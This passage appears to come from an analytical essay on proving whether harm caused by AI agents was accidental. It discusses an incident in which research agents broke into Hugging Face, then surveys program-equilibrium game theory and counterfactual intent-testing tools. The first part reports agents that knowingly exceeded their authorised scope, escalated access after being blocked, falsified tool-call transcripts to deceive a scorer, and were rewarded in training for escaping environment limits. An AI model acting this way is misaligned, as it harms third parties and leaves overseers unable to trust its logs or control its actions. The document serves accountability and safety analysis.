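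OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The first two work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and interviewed nine of its researchers. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most entries were fragments of files, and once assembled, the entries came to somewhat over 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

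### What Hugging Face could reconstruct without OpenAI

Hugging Face learned a lot about the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its monitoring software flagged the intrusion and that the company then had language-model agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker events. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later, fuller timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs on an outside computer that the attackers had used, so the reconstruction depended partly on what the attackers left behind.

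The two companies linked the break-in to OpenAI on 20 July, when they compared evidence. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the break-in. Its investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Each company could see that the details matched its own records, so neither had to rely on the other's word.

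A victim's records can also rule out some kinds of accident. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. A runaway loop like A's doesn't give its changes a false label. Because the label was on Hugging Face's own system, the company could have rejected a claim that faulty code caused the incident without seeing the agent's reasoning.

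Motive was harder to establish. The timeline that Schneier quotes describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. This was a reasonable inference, which is how Hugging Face presents it, and OpenAI gives much the same explanation in its own report. The reasoning traces supported a somewhat different explanation.

### What the agents knew and wanted

Many of the agents believed that their tasks were impossible, and they had already worked out how to compute the flags without solving anything. They held back because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. They had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. According to its labels, 97 agents had information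 about the scorer or access to it among their reasons, and 89 had solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the primary motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to inspect these labels closely, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate.

In fact, OpenAI ran no such check on the transcripts, so the agents could simply have submitted the flags they had computed. They broke into Hugging Face because of a false belief, but the break-in wasn't an accident of the "false belief" kind, because they were mistaken about what they stood to gain, not about what they were doing to the company.

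The traces show that some agents knew the attack was outside the task's scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no case in which an agent had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. Opus 4.7, by contrast, took the real company for part of the exercise in two runs. The systematic check for such awareness covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, so nobody has established that all 700 agents knew.

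A few agents held back, which makes it harder to argue that the rest couldn't tell right from wrong. One refused to take part and called the attack malicious. Another, which was itself taking part in the break-in, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

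Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the agents intended to get into Hugging Face's systems, because they would have had no reason to break in if they had been guaranteed access anyway. That access falls under aim, as a means to an end. The agents had no evident interest in the company's losses, which fall under knowing indifference at best. The accident claim fails for the agents under either category.

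### What OpenAI intended, and what it could have foreseen

OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended, and the instructions support this. Wijk and colleagues confirm that each agent was instructed to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Someone who wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face would not have written that. It is also hard to see what OpenAI could have gained from the attack.

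An accident claim covers both the agent and its operator, so OpenAI can't make one in full. It can claim only that its staff neither wanted the harm nor knowingly accepted it.

Foresight is a more awkward matter for OpenAI than intention, and here the best evidence comes from its own report. OpenAI gives this sequence:

- On 26 May, or about then, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
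- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software store as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The staff on call advised that the run need not stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator rights over the software store. They took it offline and blocked the routes they knew of.
- On 7 July, the cyber tests resumed. By the next day, agents had found new routes.

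OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the agents' communication at the time, and that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier reaction. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for getting around the limits of its environment, and that this behaviour became more frequent during one training run.

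All this makes a fair case for negligence. Whether it was recklessness depends on what the on-call staff understood on 27 June and what the people who approved the restart understood on 7 July. The agents' transcripts can't show this, and the outside investigators were not allowed to examine those decisions.

### Entries that were false, missing or unread

Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of the transcripts, or just over 7%, contained falsified tool calls, which did not match what the agent's computer had done. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. The falsifications they found were all small, obvious trials, and the agents said they meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people. More skilful falsification would be harder to detect, so the true figure may be higher.

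OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The investigators say falsified outputs appeared in the transcripts they received. Both accounts can be true if the logs and the transcripts were separate records, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they had no chance to address the difference.

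A tamper-evident log would not have caught these falsifications, because the entries were false from the start. Unlike in the booking dispute, where the operator is the suspected forger, the agents did the forging here, and the operator had every reason to want an accurate log. The remedy is a record the agent can't reach, such as the victim's server log or a recorder outside the agent's machine.

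A search of all the transcripts found no attempts by the agents to doctor their reasoning, and they seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read it. So in this case the reasoning trace was less tainted than the action log, although it is usually the weaker evidence. That may change if agents come to expect investigators to read their traces.

To measure how much of the record was missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They identified the likely author of 99 and found the exact action for 93. They estimate that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because some transcripts broke off early and some had lost stretches when the agent's machine reset. Any harmed party can use the same test. If B holds 10,000 requests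 from A's agent, it can pick 100 at random and ask A to find each one in the log.

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then some 200 more, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Together they contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators learned of the successful falsification on their third visit, when they had the fuller set. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, their report would have left it out.

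Nobody could read all the transcripts, because most were very long and many ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million tokens, 1,300 of them would come to about two billion words, which would take one person more than 50 working years to read at 300 words a minute. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. This took roughly $400,000 worth of model use, which OpenAI provided free. Spending that much is plausible for an attack of this size, but far too much for a dispute over an hour's outage at a booking firm.

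Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues say that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When it wrote up the malicious change with the innocent label, it did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to review the matter, suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change. Sol also once missed a large amount of data and once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

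These faults affect the findings in different ways. A reader that is too charitable to the agents would be less likely to conclude that they knew they were out of bounds, so that finding is more believable. The same bias weakens the more reassuring finding that the agents hardly ever tried to deceive people.

### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI decided what the investigators could look into. The agreement listed seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI had asked for one of them, on whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded the message boards of May, the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, and OpenAI's handling of the incident. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it limited that text to 30 passages of verbatim reasoning.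 The private version had more than 100.

METR had itself set a higher standard in late July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises what METR thought a thorough investigation would need, which can be compared with what the team got:

| METR's standard | What Wijk and colleagues had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only; OpenAI had locked away the research model behind 95% of the attackers |
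| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct the incident | A little over 90% of the activity on the board, with approximate times for each action |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | None; how the behaviour arose was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The first gap matters most for judging intent. Without access to the research model, nobody outside OpenAI could put it back in the same situation to see whether it would attack again, or whether a clearer instruction would have stopped it.

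Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from the model credits, but METR's work depends on good relations with developers. They disclose that they knew a report like theirs could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the text notes.

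They defend the exercise on the grounds that it happened at all, and that it happened early and with unusual access. OpenAI gave them access while its own inquiry was still running, provided more than a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and twice invited them back when they reported that their data were incomplete. They call this an "excellent precedent" and add that companies need some reason to share damaging information voluntarily.

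The published report gives some support to that defence. It corrects the accepted account of the motive and discloses that agents falsified part of the record, and a compliant reviewer would probably not have volunteered either point. The report is much stronger evidence of what the agents did and knew than OpenAI's word alone, but Hugging Face still has only OpenAI's word for what the company's staff knew before 8 July.

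## Publishing the agent's policy or program in advance

OpenAI's instructions to its agents were among the best evidence that the company had not wanted them to attack Hugging Face. But outsiders saw those instructions only after the attack, when OpenAI invited them to look. An operator can avoid this weakness by disclosing its agent's rules, instructions or code before anything goes wrong.

Suppose A had published three rules for its purchasing agent: wait ten seconds for an answer, retry a reservation at most three times, and stop for an hour if the other system reports an overload. A's log shows that the agent tried to make one reservation. Under the rules, that could produce at most four requests, but B received 10,000. Either something stopped the agent from following the rules, which would be a fault in execution, or the rules never governed the agent and A's declaration was false.

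B's own records can help distinguish these two explanations. If B's system answered slowly 2,000 times in the previous year, and A's agent gave up after three retries every time, the rules probably governed the agent then. A saboteur could still have followed the rules until the day of the attack and then switched programs, so B would also want proof of which program ran that day.

A published policy can also count against the operator. If A's rules had allowed unlimited retries, the flood would have followed the policy, and A could not blame faulty execution. This gives operators a reason to write vague policies. If the only rule is that the agent "may retry as needed", no flood can break it, and B has no standard to apply.

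### How much an operator can disclose

| What A publishes | What B can learn from it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A behavioural document, such as a model specification (a developer's description of how its model should behave) | Which conduct A or its vendor calls acceptable | Whether the agent behaves that way |
| The agent's instructions | Which goals and limits A set | How the model interprets them |
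| The code around the model | The exact retry cap, waiting limit and stopping rules | What the model decides where the code leaves it a choice |
| The model's weights (the numbers that training sets, often billions of them) | How the agent behaves on any input B cares to try, if B also has the code and instructions | Why it behaves that way |

The instructions are the most useful item for judging A's intent, because A wrote them. Code is better for spotting a fault. If A promises three retries in a published document but also publishes code that resets the retry counter after every timeout, B can see the contradiction, which looks more like a programmer's mistake than a plan. An operator that rents its model from a vendor usually can't publish the weights.

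A promise in words also needs somebody to interpret it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) compares two ways for agents to record a deal in a board game where they cover tiles for each other. Some deals become code that enforces itself, while others stay in ordinary language and a judge decides during play what they require. B could check a cap of three retries by counting, but would need a judge to interpret "a reasonable number of attempts".

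Agents often know much less about each other than this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a model that others can query but whose internals they can't inspect, and of agents that know only that they come from the same company or model family.

### Fixing the policy on a known date

A policy on A's website proves little if A can edit it after the flood. A can deposit a fingerprint of the policy with an outsider, as with a log. If A does this on 1 March and the flood happens on 10 June, A can't change "unlimited" to "three" between those dates without B noticing.

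The deposit also lets A keep the policy secret until there is a dispute. If the policy is short, B could guess it by computing the fingerprints of "at most one retry", "at most two retries" and so on until one matched. A can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before computing the fingerprint, and revealing the string along with the policy.

A dishonest operator could deposit fingerprints of ten different policies and later produce whichever one suited it. The contract should therefore allow only one policy in force at a time, and every log entry should include that policy's fingerprint. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that commitments to a strategy or program also have problems when the other side can't inspect all the code, or when its owner can change it after the inspection.

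Secrecy also has a drawback, because B cannot rely on a policy it has not seen when deciding whether to deal with A. If B sees the policy only after a harm, the policy can still help explain what happened.

### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied what players gain if they can read each other's programs before acting. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player can gain by replacing only its own.

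Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept in 1988 and Tennenholtz with formalising it. Tennenholtz's own paper of that name (2004) started from the observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that can be compared with other files. Caspar Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in episode 49 of the AXRP podcast, that the setting goes back to about 1984 and that researchers reinvented it about three times. The early papers all arrived at the same simple program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and otherwise defects. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) attributes this program to McAfee.

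With the usual payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, A's options against a B that submits this program are:

| A's program | A's move | B's move | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of B's | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |

In an ordinary single round, A could earn 5 points by defecting against a cooperating B. Here, any change to A's program also changes B's move, so A can't do better than 3 points and the two copies are in equilibrium. This makes cooperation stable in a single round, without any threat of later retaliation.

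Publishing programs makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium. Tennenholtz showed that nearly any result can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player could secure alone, which is 1 point here, so some lopsided results qualify too. For example, A might always cooperate while B defects in a third of cases. A would average 2 points and B about 3.7, but A would have no reason to change its program if B's program responded to any change by always defecting.

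The exact-copy program is also brittle. Oesterheld told Filan that an extra space is enough to break it, and so is writing "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", which means the same thing. A and B could agree on a common text beforehand, but a purchasing agent and a booking system do different jobs, so only a small module that decides whether to cooperate could be identical in both.

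### Proving or simulating cooperation

A less brittle program would respond to what the other program does rather than how its code is written. LaVictoire announced an approach of this kind in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. He developed it with Bárász and four others, and it appeared in 2014. Their program tries to prove mathematically that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds a proof.

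Two such programs will cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will, which seems circular. The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. By this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy. The system can prove from the code that if a proof of P exists, the program will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. A proof of P therefore exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

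A real program can't search for a proof forever. In 2019, Critch extended Löb's theorem to searches with a limit on proof length, and cooperation still follows if the limit is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues call the limited version DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". No opponent can exploit it, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will cooperate, and a sound proof system proves only true statements.

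CupodBot is the mirror image of DupocBot. It cooperates unless it can prove that the other side will defect. The two resemble opposite ways of handling an accident claim, with DupocBot presuming guilt and CupodBot presuming innocence. Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when they meet. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects, and CupodBot cooperates and gets nothing. The proof is for one particular proof system, and a program called Lean checked it. The result suggests that an operator that excuses whatever it can't disprove will lose out to one that demands proof, even if the second operator doesn't plan to exploit anyone.

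Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) replaced the proof with a simulation. His program cooperates unconditionally with some small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but every run has a 5% chance of cooperating unconditionally. The chain therefore stops after 20 runs on average, and every program further up the chain copies the cooperative move. Against this program, a player who submits one that always defects earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, compared with 3 for a player who submits Oesterheld's program.

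*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extended the idea to any number of players whose programs share a source of random numbers. Both approaches take computing effort. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that simulations may run for a long time and that proving how an arbitrary program will behave is very hard.

### When a program's move goes wrong

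All of these results assume that the move a program chooses is the move that happens. Oesterheld told Filan that it is unclear how harshly to treat a player who cooperates 95% of the time instead of always, and that papers in the field mostly don't formalise such questions. The booking dispute is one of these unformalised cases, but we can work out what each program would do if 5% of moves came out reversed.

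The exact-copy program compares code and ignores past behaviour, so a slip never sets off retaliation. If two copies play repeatedly, each averages about 2.95 points a round, whereas two tit-for-tat players average 2.25. Any harm between two genuine copies is also an accident, because neither program ever chooses to defect against its copy. This would be clear support for A's claim, but only if the published program is the one that acted. A cheat could publish an exact-copy program and send the flood from another program.

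Whether the proof-based program's proof holds depends on where the error arises. If the network garbles a request after A's program has chosen correctly, the proof is still valid, because it concerns the choice. If the program has a 5% chance of defecting, "this program will cooperate" is false and nobody can prove it, so a partner that requires this proof defects every time. To cooperate, the partner would have to accept proof of a weaker statement, such as that the program cooperates with a probability of at least 95%.

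Simulation copes well if errors affect only the real moves, in which case each side cooperates 95% of the time. If errors also reverse simulated moves, they build up along the chain. Let c be the chance that a program's move ends up cooperative. The program chooses to cooperate with probability 0.05 + 0.95c, and errors then reverse 5% of the choices in either direction:

c = 0.05 + 0.9 × (0.05 + 0.95c)

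This gives c ≈ 0.66. If the chance of unconditional cooperation is 1% instead of 5%, c falls to about 0.54. Oesterheld describes his program as similar to tit-for-tat, and it shares tit-for-tat's sensitivity to errors.

So B should simulate what A's agent would choose, without adding random faults. But B should include slow answers, because they could trigger a bug in A's retry code and let B see the flood before it happened.

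### Private facts for a suitable counterpart only

A program and the evidence that clears its owner may both contain facts that the owner wants to keep from rivals. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) works out what happens if a player can disclose such facts only to a counterpart whose program meets certain conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton published a later version as *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023).

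They illustrate the problem with two countries that are close to war over territory. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2 is strong, and makes an offer suited to a weak opponent. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. Without an inspection, country 1 thinks the weak point is equally likely to be in either of two places, and it won't risk a surprise attack because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. An inspection would show it where to attack. A strong country 2 may therefore refuse the inspection, and the two go to war although a deal could have left both better off.

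In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each player submits a device that examines the other devices, then decides whether to disclose its player's private facts and how to act. If all players submitted the agreed devices, each device discloses its player's facts to the others and carries out its part of the deal. If one player submitted something else, the others tell that player nothing and punish it. Country 2 could therefore admit inspectors on condition that country 1's device rules out the surprise attack.

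The main result is that any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what it would expect to get while being punished. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse. An earlier theorem by Forges (2013) covered only outcomes where no player would want to lie about its private facts. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop that restriction because their players can withhold facts but can't fake them.

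This is a strong assumption, and there are several others. The commitments must be binding, and the players need a trustworthy shared source of random numbers. They must also start with the same beliefs about how likely the private facts are. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the necessary degree of transparency and commitment, and they present the result as an ideal to work towards.

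The abstract devices recognise only exact copies, so they also wrote a version for ordinary programs, building on Oesterheld's simulations. It has a small weakness, because with a small probability ε a program cooperates without checking. A cheat can gain at most

u × (1 ÷ (1 − ε)² − 1)

where u is the largest payoff that any player can get in the game. If u is €20,000, that is about €406 for an ε of 1%, and about €2,160 for an ε of 5%.

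In the booking dispute, A may be in country 2's position. The settings that prove the retry loop was an accident would also show how A's agent reacts to slow answers. A hostile B could then slow its answers on purpose to waste the agent's time. A could offer the settings on condition that B's system is committed to using them only to check A's claim, and to lifting the ban if they support it.

A can't show its whole program without revealing the private facts inside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for the strategy from the code that holds those facts. They also suggest placing copies of both agents in a sealed environment, where the copies can read each other but pass on only the results. They add that agents from different developers may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate.

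In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical to ask agents to reveal their strategies or source code. Instead, they have each agent announce only its next action. All agents see these proposals, which become binding only if every agent commits. The researchers prove that mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. A's agent could announce that it will send at most 50 requests in the next hour, which discloses almost nothing and still gives B a clear standard. But in their model the environment enforces the commitments, so an agent can't break one by accident.

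### Language models as readers and writers of programs

Until recently, nearly all work on program games was theoretical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. To stop models from relying on clues such as a strategy's name, they also made a "masked" version without comments or class names, and an "obfuscated" one in which every name is a meaningless string.

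| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, with step-by-step reasoning | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, with step-by-step reasoning | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, without it | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Stronger models released since then would probably do better. But even the best result here included about 29 wrong answers out of 239, on short programs and a question that anyone can answer by running the code, as the experimenters did to get the correct answers. The models were also significantly less accurate on programs that use chance, which is a bad sign for trying to read agents built on language models, since their behaviour usually involves chance too.

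In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against other copies of itself. Before writing each new program, it could read its opponent's previous one. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times, with each player writing ten programs per run.

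GPT-4o labelled only 9.9% of programs from the second onward as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous code. The deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses most often, and only they regularly wrote code designed to mislead a reader, but they didn't substantially outperform their opponents. The agents with cooperative instructions lost only a moderate amount to the other two types.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which successful types of agent spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could come to dominate. In a grid game about collecting coins, the plain payoff-maximisers always took over. So reading each other's code didn't reliably lead these agents to cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites this mix of cooperative and deceptive behaviour as a reason for practical safeguards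 when commitments depend on program inspection.

Human programmers have also exploited programs that read code superficially. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code as a sign of cooperation. He thinks the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

### What reading can't settle

A retry rule may take ten lines of code, so B can check every case. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can read them to find the rule for overloaded servers. Publishing the weights lets B test the model's behaviour, but only on a small fraction of the possible inputs.

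Even for ordinary code, no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever flood B. This follows from Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish. Suppose an instruction to flood B is added to the end of a program that doesn't otherwise flood B. A procedure that could always predict the flood could then also tell whether the original program finishes, which is impossible.

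This rules out a universal test, but many particular programs are still easy to check. Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* reports that Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops, which always finish. A could likewise write its retry code in a simple form with a fixed cap. Formal tools can also answer narrower questions about a single decision.

Developers can also hide behaviours in a program or model in ways that withstand inspection.

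Partial disclosure may achieve nothing if it leaves room for hidden changes. Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can make their programs do anything without changing what the other side observes. They prove that, unless players choose among programs at random, the possible outcomes are the same as with no disclosure. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual defection. They give testing as an example. If B has tested A's agent in 500 situations, A can change how the agent behaves in all others without B noticing. Tests deter A only if the agent can't tell them from real use.

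*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that a player who moves first loses the advantage of committing to a move if the other player's observation of that move is even slightly noisy. If B is sure that A will follow its policy, B will attribute any sign of a violation to noise, so A can break the policy without B reacting. This is a reason to publish exact rules and let B check exactly whether A followed them.

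### What A should publish

Rivals can copy published code and instructions or look for weaknesses in them. If they learn the highest price that A's agent will accept, they can charge it. The benefit of publishing may still exceed these losses. By the earlier estimate, the relationship is worth about €92,000 more to A if B excuses 90% of accidents than if it excuses none. If publishing the policy made this difference, A would gain as long as publication cost it less than that. If A's log and B's server records would have persuaded B anyway, publication would add little.

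Transparency also poses a risk to people outside the relationship. In simulated prisoner's dilemmas, Duclaux and colleagues found that more transparency led to more cooperation, but they treat this cooperation as a model of collusion, for example between an AI system and the system meant to monitor it. Two firms' agents that can read each other's code might also keep prices high more easily.

A can avoid most of these drawbacks by publishing only a small part of its program. It could route the model's requests through a short piece of ordinary code that allows at most four per reservation and stops for an hour after an overload message, whatever the model proposes. This code contains no prices and nothing worth copying. B can read all of it and see, without understanding the model, that it won't let through 10,000 requests for one reservation if it works as written. The instructions, the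 rest of the code and the weights can stay private, with dated fingerprints in case an examiner needs them later.

The published cap would not help B explain a harm that stays within it. If A's agent made 2,500 separate reservations with four requests each, it would send the same 10,000 requests without breaking any rule. A could add a limit on the total per hour, but A cannot list in advance every way an agent can do harm. For harms A had not listed, B would have to examine how the agent came to its decision.

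## Replaying the decision under changed conditions

Agents with different aims can act the same way in one situation and differently in another. An examiner can therefore restore A's agent to its state just before the flood, change one input, and check whether the agent still floods B. This shows what the agent's actions depended on, whereas a replay on unchanged inputs, as in PeerReview, shows only whether the declared program produced the logged actions.

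### Three cars and two questions

Judson and colleagues built a tool called soid to examine the crash at the intersection in this way. The reasonable, the impatient and the pathological car all drove off when the other car signalled a right turn, so the log can't tell them apart. The investigator therefore asks two counterfactual questions, meaning questions about situations that did not occur:

1. Could a different turn signal have made the car wait?
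2. If the car had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn, would it have waited, for example to lure the other car into its path?

| Car | Could a different signal make it wait? | Would it wait after arriving first? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Pathological | No | Yes |

The reasonable car moved because it relied on the signal, so a different signal can make it wait. The impatient car moves in every case. The pathological car waits when waiting makes a crash more likely. If the answer to question 1 is yes, the investigator can skip question 2.

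Judson and colleagues tried this on three cars in a simulated town. The cars shared the same code and differed only in what their training rewarded. The standard car was penalised heavily for crashes and rewarded for speed, the impatient car was rewarded only for speed, and the pathological car was rewarded mostly for crashes. The experimenters therefore knew the right answer for each car, and soid's results matched it.

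An investigator can use soid to check every value in a chosen range, rather than running the program with only a few other signals and positions. The tool first runs the program with a symbol in place of an input value, a technique called symbolic execution. Where the program branches, soid follows every possible branch and records its condition. This produces a logical formula that describes all the paths through the program. A solver called Z3 then looks for input values that fit both the formula and the behaviour in question. If it finds some, the investigator gets a concrete example. If none exist, soid has proved that the program never behaves that way within the range.

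Suppose A's retry code sends another request whenever B takes more than one second to answer. Symbolic execution finds two paths, one for answers within a second and one for later answers. The investigator asks whether any answer within a second leads to another request, and the solver proves that none does. The investigator then checks whether changing the supplier's name can change the number of requests. If A had hidden a line that ignores only B's answers, the solver would find it. If no name makes a difference, the code did not treat B differently from other suppliers.

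The running times depend mostly on how many paths the program can take:

| Question about the car | Paths | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Did it move in the logged situation? | 1 | About 4 seconds |
| Would another turn signal change its decision? | 3 | About 8 seconds |
| The same, with an irrelevant third car nearby | 3 | About 17 seconds |
| Would another signal or any position in a range change it? | 19 | 139 to 280 seconds |

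The last question let both the signal and the position vary, so the standard car sometimes waited there too. This question distinguished the pathological car from the impatient one, but only the question about the signal alone distinguished the standard car from both.

soid can also find faults outside the part of the program that makes the decision. In another example, a program calculates a patient's body mass index and passes it to a decision tree, which rates the patient's health risk. The program expects kilograms and metres but receives pounds and inches, so the index comes out about 700 times too low. The tree works correctly, and testing it alone would reveal nothing. soid analyses the whole program, and took about four seconds to find a weight at which the program would have rated the patient as high-risk. If only absurd weights have that effect, the error is probably in the code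 around the tree. A would have to show the same kind of fault if it claimed that its agent chose one reservation and faulty code sent 10,000.

The method works only on deterministic programs, and Judson and colleagues leave deep neural networks, the kind of model behind language-model agents, to future work. An examiner could therefore use it on A's retry loop but not on a language model that decides whether to retry. The examiner must also assume that the log and the program are genuine.

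### How close the agent came to maximising the harm

When chance affects the outcome, a yes-or-no answer isn't enough. Cano Córdoba and colleagues start from a model of the environment that lists its possible states and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For each state, they compute three probabilities of the harm: the highest that any policy could achieve, the lowest, and the agent's own. These give two measures:

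scope of agency = highest − lowest

intention quotient = (agent's own − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

Suppose the most destructive policy would give B a 90% chance of an outage, the most careful one 10%, and A's agent 70%. The scope is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, so the agent was three quarters of the way from the most careful policy to the most destructive. If the two extremes were 90% and 80%, the scope would be only 0.1, and the quotient would mean little because B would probably have gone down whatever the agent did. For a sequence of states, the method averages both the scope and the quotient, giving more weight in the quotient's average to states where the agent had more influence.

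In a case study by Cano Córdoba and colleagues, a car hits a pedestrian at a crossing. The road is slippery, and a parked truck hides the pedestrian from view. If the scope is at least 0.5, they call behaviour intentional when the quotient is at least 0.75 and unintentional when it is at most 0.25. They compare the car only with policies that keep moving when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because otherwise the standard for care would be a car that never drives.

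The original sequence had a quotient of 0.73, but its scope of 0.18 was too low to support a judgment. The program therefore generated similar scenarios, five at a time. It varied the slippery stretch of road, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck was there.

| Scenarios | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 0.73 | 0.18 | Not reported |
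| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 53 seconds |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 147 seconds |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 227 seconds |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 318 seconds |

With 21 scenarios, the car met both thresholds for intentional behaviour. The times are for an ordinary desktop processor and a model with about 120,000 states.

In a comparison of three driving agents, the method classed one as intentional after 21 scenarios, with a final quotient of 0.86, and another as unintentional after 26, with a final quotient of 0.14. The third was still undecided at the program's limit of 100 scenarios, with a final quotient of 0.53.

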